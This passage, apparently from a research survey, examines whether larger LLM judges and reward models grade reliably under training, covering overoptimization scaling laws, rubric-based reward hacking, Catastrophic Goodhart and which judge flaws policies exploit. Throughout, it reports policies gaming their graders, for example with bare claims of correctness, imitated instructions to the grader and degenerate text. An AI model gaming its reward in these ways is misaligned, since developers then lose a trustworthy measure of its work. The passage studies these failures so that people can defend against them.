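The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores, each of which is 0 or 1. They prove that even with unlimited judge labels, no unbiased method can make n expert labels worth more than

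n × 1/(1 − ρ²).

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can replace at most half of the expert labels.

Suppose, for example, that a new model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, so 1,000 expert labels plus any number of judge labels are worth about 1,640 expert labels.

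A larger judge raises this limit only if it improves faster than the models it evaluates. If the judge and the new model both rise from 90% to 99% accuracy, the judge still can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than a factor of 2, because the errors it has to find have become as rare as its own. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the mistakes could reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to 20.

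The possible saving was below a factor of two in almost every test on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and on MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons. The exceptions were mainly cases where leading 2024 models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

Dorner and colleagues assume that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Where judging is much easier, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, an LLM judge can save more expert labour. Their theorem is about measuring a model's average score, so it doesn't rule out a policy learning from an equally capable judge. But to confirm that training improved quality on a hard task, a developer needs a reference evaluator, and for the most capable models, checking requires roughly the same order of expert labour with or without an LLM judge.

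### Graders that learn without human labels

Since human labels are scarce and noisy, some researchers have tried to train graders mostly on unlabelled text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split passages of mathematical web text in two and trained a reward model to score each opening's true continuation higher than the continuations of other passages in the same batch. For example, the opening of a proof about prime numbers should score higher with the rest of that proof than with part of another.

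The extra training used only 11 million tokens, all about mathematics, whereas models such as Llama were pretrained on trillions. At the best points of the training run, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B had still improved by 16.1 points on the mathematics section of the benchmark RewardBench v2, by 5.4 on safety and by 7.4 on the other sections. The baseline was the same model with an untrained scoring layer, which couldn't be expected to rank answers well. Eleven million tokens about mathematics can't teach a model much about which requests are dangerous, so the model probably had much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the extra training taught it to express that knowledge as a score. This supports the optimists' first premise, that models acquire grading knowledge in pretraining.

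The gain depended heavily on the choice of wrong continuations. When Fan and colleagues split passages only between sentences, the wrong continuations usually came from unrelated texts and were easy to reject, and the average gain dropped from 7.7 points to 0.8. Web text is nearly free, but a grader still needs plausible wrong answers to learn from it.

Larger pretrained models made more accurate graders. On RewardBench v2, where random guessing would score about 25%, Llama scored 33.2% at 1 billion parameters and 36.2% at 3 billion, while Qwen2.5 scored 46.2% at 3 billion and 57.0% at 7 billion. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 scored 10 points higher than Llama, so the choice of model family mattered about as much as increasing Qwen2.5 from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

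*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different approach called POLAR. They collected answers to the same prompts from many language models. Each training example contains two answers from one model and a third from another, and the reward model is trained to score the matching pair higher than the mismatched pair. If the prompt asks for a short story, the reward model learns to recognize which stories came from the same model, without any labels for which story is better. A short second stage then uses human rankings to teach it which differences people care about.

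POLAR grades a new answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and gives a higher score the closer the match. This makes it less general, because a person or a strong model has to supply a good answer to every training prompt, and one may not be available for the hardest open-ended tasks.

Dou and colleagues trained five versions with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out examples closely followed two power laws:

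L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425 and L = 2.4 × C^−0.0342,

where N is the number of parameters and C is the computing power spent on training. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.0342, or about 0.92, a fall of roughly 8%. A thousand times the compute lowers it by about 21%. The improvement is slow but regular, as it is for language models that predict text.

This curve supports only cautious forecasts, because its loss measures how well the reward model tells models apart, and nobody has shown how much a given fall in that loss reduces the number of wrong answers the reward model accepts. The largest reward model on the curve is also tiny by current standards. C is the compute for POLAR's own training, so the law doesn't show what happens when a developer pretrains a larger language model and then uses it as a judge.

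### Parameters are not the same as pretraining

Optimists predict gains from more pretraining, which can mean more parameters, more text or both. A common approximation for the compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the pretraining text. Most comparisons of graders vary only N. Within the Qwen2.5 family this is a reasonable stand-in for compute, because Alibaba used roughly the same text for all sizes, up to about 18 trillion tokens. The rise from 61.9% to 81.5% in the citation study then corresponds to about 21 times the pretraining compute.

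Across model families, parameter count is a poor guide to grading accuracy. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. By the formula, pretraining Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B took between 7 and 9 × 10²³ operations each. After the same judge training by Tong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on citations and Qwen3-4B scored 77.3%, as expected if compute mattered most. But Llama 3.1 8B scored only 57.9%, below Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had less than a quarter of its compute.

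Before judge training, Llama scored 46.3% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.2%. The training raised Llama's score by 11.6 points and Qwen's by 26.4. Something other than the amount of pretraining made Qwen much easier to train as a judge, perhaps the mix of text or the later stages of Qwen's own training.

In these studies, larger models in a family usually grade better, which fits the optimists' view. But none of them measured how much of the gain would come from pretraining on more text at a fixed model size. A cleaner experiment would take copies of one model saved at different points in its pretraining, give each the same judge training and test them on the same answers.

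### What fixed tests leave out

Nearly all of these results come from choices between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced two of the most common sources of comparison data, distinguishes such choices from scoring a single answer. It warns that single scores can miss subtle differences and may shift more when the judge model changes. Comparisons are therefore easier to get right, but they don't give a false-positive rate. A judge can correctly pick the better of two flawed research plans without noticing that both would fail.

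The same thing can happen in training. Tong and colleagues rewarded each research idea by the share of the other ideas in its group that it beat. If all the ideas are poor, the best of them still gets the highest reward. That may be fine early on, when any improvement helps, but the developer can't tell from the reward whether the policy has ever produced a good idea.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare errors. On a task where only 1% of answers are right, a grader needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% for 95% of the answers it accepts to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a grader meets that rate, a tester would need to see it reject about 6,000 wrong answers without accepting any. The main citation test has only 1,000 pairs in total. Two graders with the same score on it could differ a hundredfold in how often they accept a convincing fake.

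Fixed tests don't reliably predict how useful a grader will be in training. Dou and colleagues released their grader, POLAR, in two sizes, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The two scored nearly the same on preference tests (79.7% and 81.0% on science and technology questions), but policies trained with the larger one performed clearly better on average.

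## Does a larger grader train a better model?

Researchers have to train policies against a grader, then check the results with a reference evaluator, to learn how useful the grader is for training. In most of these experiments, larger or more accurate graders trained better policies. But the grader with the highest static accuracy did not always train the best policy, and policy quality still fell late in some runs.

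### A reward model in place of people

Later studies build on the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this reference evaluator to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model and used the reference evaluator only to measure the quality of the answers.

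They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, so the policy doesn't change. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, which predates GRPO.

One riddle in the data is about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the reference evaluator scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which the evaluator scored at −0.34. The evaluator made mistakes too. When the reward model picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 answers, the evaluator scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

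### Where quality peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the results followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its answers become less like the ones it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling, KL depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. Let d be the square root of KL, and let R be the average gain in quality according to the reference evaluator. The fitted curves were

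R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

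d = e^(α/β − 1),

and the gain there is β times this distance.

Larger reward models did better under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the size grew. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to d ≈ 4.5 and the gain rises to 1.79. The developer can then train for longer and get a better policy, but still has to stop at the peak.

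β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. A line of that kind reaches zero at some finite size, and a grader of that size would never wear out. Optimists could read the trend that way, but reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters can't show whether β really reaches zero or levels off first. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the trends may break once policies can.

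The formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by repairing the grader along the way. Suppose the developer splits a run of length d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round would give. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail for very short rounds. If it holds even roughly, fresh labels can be worth as much as a much larger reward model.

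Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, helped less. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise quality at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their settings.

*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

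### How much more labels add

A reward model also needs labels, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much additional labels help. The study used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference evaluator and trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that it had labeled. The best quality each grader could reach through best-of-n sampling, with up to 8,192 answers, rose in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

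Growth under this formula is very slow. Repeating the gain from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and by that formula 150 million would be enough. Either number is far more than people could label.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit. If Δ is the gain in quality, σ the spread of quality among answers, K the largest KL the developer allows and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt, then

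Δ ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Moving the policy further therefore stops helping once K exceeds what the labels can support. But the proof assumes that a grader has no information about answers missing from the comparisons. Pretraining may give it a great deal of that information, and the optimists' argument depends on this, so the limit doesn't count against their argument. The experiments also involved no policy training, only selecting and reweighting answers the starting policy had already generated.

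### Larger judges of short stories

Those graders output only a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the experiment with language models as judges and on creative writing, which no program can check. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written to the same prompt and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a reference evaluator with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on other pairs to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

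The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, a policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the update made that story more likely and the other less likely. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the software dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

The reference evaluator also compared stories from different points in training. Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, where a lead of D points means an expected win rate of

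1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Larger judges trained better policies. When the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, the highest rating for a 4-billion-parameter policy was 1,488 with a 4-billion judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion judge. The 231-point lead means the reference evaluator would choose the best stories from the 14-billion run over those from the 4-billion run about 79% of the time. Enlarging the judge therefore helped even when it was already as large as the policy. A curve fitted to all the runs predicts a gain of about 136 points from doubling such a judge, compared with 176 from doubling the policy, but the curve has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 runs.

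However, the smaller judges learned from the same reference evaluator that later rated the policies. A larger judge may copy that evaluator more closely, including its mistakes, and the evaluator would then rate a policy highly for learning those mistakes. Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. Human ratings of the finished stories could show whether larger judges trained better policies, but Raychev and colleagues collected none. They also used models from only one family, Qwen3.

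A high rating apparently didn't always mean good writing. In the run where both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this, because each story may look fine on its own.

A larger judge doesn't always bring a large gain. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B raised the weaker policy's scores by 1 to 3 points out of 100 on four tests. The stronger policy's scores changed by −0.1 to +0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, came from the same model family as the larger judge, so it may have favored the policies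 trained with that judge.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of judge at each size. An answer-only judge outputs just its choice and learned by imitating the reference evaluator's verdicts. A reasoning judge writes out its thoughts first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judge was more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy that trained against the answer-only judge reached the higher peak:

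| Policy | Judge | Lead of the policy with the answer-only judge, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
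| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the ratings, and repeating the training runs could change the results by more. Larger size also helped less reliably with reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,507 when trained with the 8-billion reasoning judge and 1,451 with the 14-billion one.

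One run shows overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion policy's rating from its own 4-billion reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and either difference could explain the result, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse to train against. The reference evaluator was also an answer-only judge, so it may share tendencies with the other answer-only judges when scoring unfamiliar stories. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from two of the settings. It chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the setting with the identical openings,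 it chose that side in only 17 of 40.

A second result comes from comparing versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy against each version. The version with 79.2% static accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This was a single comparison, again with the same reference evaluator, but it suggests that the judge with the highest test score may not always train the best policy.

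Distribution shift is one reason static accuracy can mislead in this way. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, even though some affect the policy more than others. In DPO, a wrong label reverses the direction of the update for that pair, and the damage depends on how strongly the pair moves the policy. Two judges that make the same number of errors can therefore produce different policies.

Zhang and colleagues also found that less accurate grading can train a better policy. Their judges either marked each criterion in a rubric as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings examined, but they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because GRPO can't learn from ties, and ratings break many of them. For example, if six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other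 two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties.

Accuracy still matters. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge check all criteria in one call instead of one at a time, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the policies trained with it did worse in most comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of size. Held-out loss may predict this for reward models that share a design and training method, but may not when a developer compares judges trained in different ways.

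### A weak and a strong grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) compared a weak and a strong grader. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They checked the graders against a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

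To measure reward hacking, they looked at the criteria that the policy had only just learned to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

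If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count as wrong, so the true share of wrong credits is probably higher.

Under the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share may rise because the policy is finding more grader errors to exploit, or because it is running out of real improvements to make. Either way, the weak grader's score has become a poor guide to progress.

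HealthBench provided a check on both medical runs, using different questions and a different grader. Both started at about 0.23 on its scale from 0 to 1. The run with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The run with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

The graders differed more during training than on fixed answers. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong one and nearly four times as many scientific ones. Over the training runs, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. The two counts use slightly different definitions of a wrong credit, but we would expect this increase in the ratio if the policy learned to write the kinds of answers that the weak grader wrongly credits.

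This experiment compares graders by accuracy rather than size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and among the other candidates size was a poor predictor of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria, almost as often as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62%.

Even training with the strong grader didn't make the answers better overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. The rubrics put most of their weight on what an answer included and little on penalizing errors or padding. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward inclusion, so its rising scores under the strong grader may partly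 reflect the same problem.

Training with the stronger grader limited the loss of quality. When overall quality was scored on a seven-point scale without a rubric, the medical policy fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. A larger model could reduce the remaining errors in checking criteria, but if the rubric has no criterion for accuracy, a grader that checked every criterion perfectly would still reward a padded and partly false answer.

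Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as training succeeds. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer with a weak grader could use this signal to decide when to stop, though it wouldn't reveal flaws in the rubric.

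### Do larger policies wear out a grader sooner?

A more capable policy might find a grader's errors faster, so a grader that is safe for today's policy could fail early with the next one. Experiments have given conflicting results on this.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less from optimization. But its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and real quality was about the same. In a forum summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they called this evidence "very preliminary". *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, also concludes that larger policies benefit less from this training, and that the gains from more data and computing power soon run out.

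Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached their peak much sooner under a reasoning judge, but not under an answer-only judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run under the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at both of these sizes and at the original size.

| Study | Policies | Grader | When quality peaked, according to the reference evaluator |
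|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Reward model, 12 million | At almost the same KL |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Reasoning judge, 4 billion | Near step 130 for the 8-billion policy, near step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end for the two smallest |
| Raychev and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Answer-only judge, 4 billion | At step 420 for the 4-billion policy and step 450 for the 8-billion one |
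| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | At steps 250, 200 and 400, the last of these at the end of the run |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Gao and colleagues measured how much each policy gained, while Raychev and colleagues compared the levels that policies reached. A larger policy starts higher, so it can gain less and still end up higher.

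The timing of the peak is harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues measured it by KL, while the other two studies used training steps. Converting Gao's KL to steps makes the conflict worse, because the 6-billion policy had moved less far than the smaller one after the same number of steps and so would have peaked later. Raychev and colleagues can't convert their steps to KL, because their stored KL values had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct.

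Chance may explain some of it. Each peak in Raychev and colleagues' study comes from a single run, and ratings could jump between checks. In one run with a reasoning judge, the rating fell by 76 points in ten steps. Still, a gap of 190 steps between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies is large, and another result in the same data is consistent with it. With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the answer-only judge went from 35 points behind the reasoning judge with the smallest policy to 302 ahead with the largest. Stronger policies seem to have exposed a weakness in the reasoning judge that the smallest policy didn't. If so, how long a grader remains useful would depend on the kind of errors it makes as well as its size.

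## Why do graders fail on the outputs of the model they train?

Late in some training runs, answer quality fell while the grader's score kept rising, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader for medical answers. Sceptics expect this of any grader, however large. They argue that training pushes a model towards the answers its grader overrates, so developers can't use tests on ordinary answers to predict how long the grader will stay reliable.

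### How selection favours errors

A grader is most reliable on answers like those it was trained or tested on. Training a model on the grader's scores makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for their scores. Each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and the grader's error, so the highest-scoring answers are a mix of the best and the most overrated. Stronger selection can favour either group, depending on how often the grader makes very large errors.

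Two hypothetical graders each pick the highest-scoring of n research plans. The plans' quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first grader's errors follow a bell curve of the same width. The second grader is exactly right except on one plan in 10,000. It overrates those plans by amounts so large and variable that quality doesn't affect which of them it picks.

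| Plans to choose from | Average quality of the winner, noisy grader | Chance that the second grader badly overrates at least one plan | Average quality of the winner, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

The second grader would do far better than the noisy one on a fixed test, and it picks better plans up to n = 1,000. With 100,000 plans, its choice is no better than a random one, while the noisy grader's choices are still improving. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this table shows, because the table fixes the share of overrated plans at one in 10,000, whereas a policy that earns a reward for such a plan will write more of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, names this shift in the policy's answers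 as a key trigger of reward hacking.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that penalizing the policy's KL divergence from its starting point can fail completely as a safeguard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the score as U = V + X, where V is real quality and X is the grader's error. Their result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, which means that larger errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Formally, for every a > 0,

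e^(ax) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

If the grader's scores for the untrained policy's outputs have a heavy tail, some policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the untrained policy. If the outputs' real quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the untrained one can't have gained much quality, so nearly all of its higher score is error.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose a new policy behaves like the old one, except that in a share α of its answers it exploits an error worth t extra points. The old policy gave such answers with probability q. When α is small but much larger than q, the divergence is roughly

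KL ≈ α × ln(α/q).

If α is 1/t, the average score always rises by one point, because the policy exploits bigger errors less often. The table compares a heavy tail, where q is 1/t³, with a light tail, where q is e^−t.

| Extra points per exploit (t) | Share of answers with the exploit (α) | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

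Under the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the average score stays one point higher. For comparison, choosing the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19. Quality doesn't improve, since 99.9% of the answers in the last row are the same as before. Under the light tail, the policy can't keep the higher average score with a divergence near zero.

The theorem shows only that these bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that actual training would more likely increase both the score and the KL. It also requires scores without an upper limit. A judge that answers pass or fail, or a rubric that gives a score between 0 and 1, can't make an arbitrarily large error. Developers could cap other scores too, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

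Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random text and of a chatbot's answers were mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Because the sequence was so improbable, this would require a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. A stronger search might find worse errors.

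Light tails are not enough to make these reward models safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is both light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A grader judges very good and very bad essays perfectly but makes random errors on essays within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are spread twice as widely as quality itself. The grader has no bias at any level of quality, but among the essays it scores at least 4, ordinary ones outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. Raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse.

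So the theorem's exact conditions probably don't hold for most LLM judges. The practical danger is that a grader's errors cluster on particular kinds of bad answers. Kwa and colleagues tested only two models, from different families, so we can't tell from their measurements whether more pretraining makes these clusters smaller.

### Karpathy's objection

In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy why developers don't reward a policy for each good step of a solution instead of only for the final answer. Karpathy replied that labs are trying to do this with LLM judges, but that these judges have billions of parameters and are "gameable". He said a policy trained against a judge will almost certainly find adversarial examples, which are outputs that the judge scores highly even though any person can see they are wrong. He guessed that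 such training might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

He recalled a training run on math problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then broke down into a meaningless repeated syllable, but the judge rated them as certainly correct. Its training data had included no text like this, so the judge had not learned to give such text a low score.

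Patel asked whether developers could train judges to be more robust. Karpathy said the labs were probably doing so already, by adding each nonsense answer to the judge's training data with a score of zero. But this produces a new model with its own adversarial examples, and he thinks there are infinitely many. He conceded that they would probably get harder to find after a few rounds, but he wasn't sure, because a judge may have a trillion parameters.

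That concession matters because a policy learns only from answers it writes, so an adversarial example does no harm if the policy never produces it during the run. His step counts also look too pessimistic as a general rule. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy still had nearly all of its HealthBench gain after 450 steps. So even if every judge has flaws, whether larger judges last longer depends on how quickly policies find the flaws that remain.

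### Which flaw does the policy find?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answer was actually right. They looked for 14 kinds of degenerate answer that contained no real mathematics, including meaningless text, bare claims to be correct, and imitations of instructions to the grader.

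They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = (how often the policy produces it) × (the judge's false-positive rate on it).

In one run, the policy produced one flaw in 2.13% of its answers at the start of training, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy produced another flaw in only 0.59% of answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. For each flaw, multiplying the two rates by the 256 answers the policy wrote per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which was about 3.3 for the first flaw and 1.4 for the second. Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted that the policy would exploit the first flaw before the second, and it did so at step 60.

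Across 36 main runs with seven judges, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The flaw with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six, and the one that the policy produced most often in only two. Exposure also predicted the timing. If x is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, exploitation began after roughly

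280 / x

steps. In the main runs, no flaw with x below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of training.

Static accuracy was a poor guide to how easily the policy could exploit a judge. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93% to 98%, but also raised its false-positive rate on one flaw from 13% to 63% and on another from 37% to 61%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. Scale plus ordinary judge training may therefore not be enough, because that training can make a judge both more accurate and easier to exploit.

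### Why exploitation needs hard problems

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved in one or two of eight attempts, and none on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven. The judges accepted degenerate answers equally often on both kinds of problem, so their error rates don't explain the difference.

The explanation lies in GRPO's advantages, which depend on how the rest of the group scored. In a group of eight answers with pass-or-fail scores, if q is the share that the judge accepts, an accepted answer has the advantage

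√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, and that one is an exploit, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge accepts seven, including the exploit, the exploit's advantage is only 0.35. An exploit can therefore get a larger advantage on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer that scores, than on an easy one, where honest solutions also score.

The judge also sometimes rejects the exploit, which then has a negative advantage. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate on the flaw. The average advantage of an answer with the flaw is proportional to

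(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

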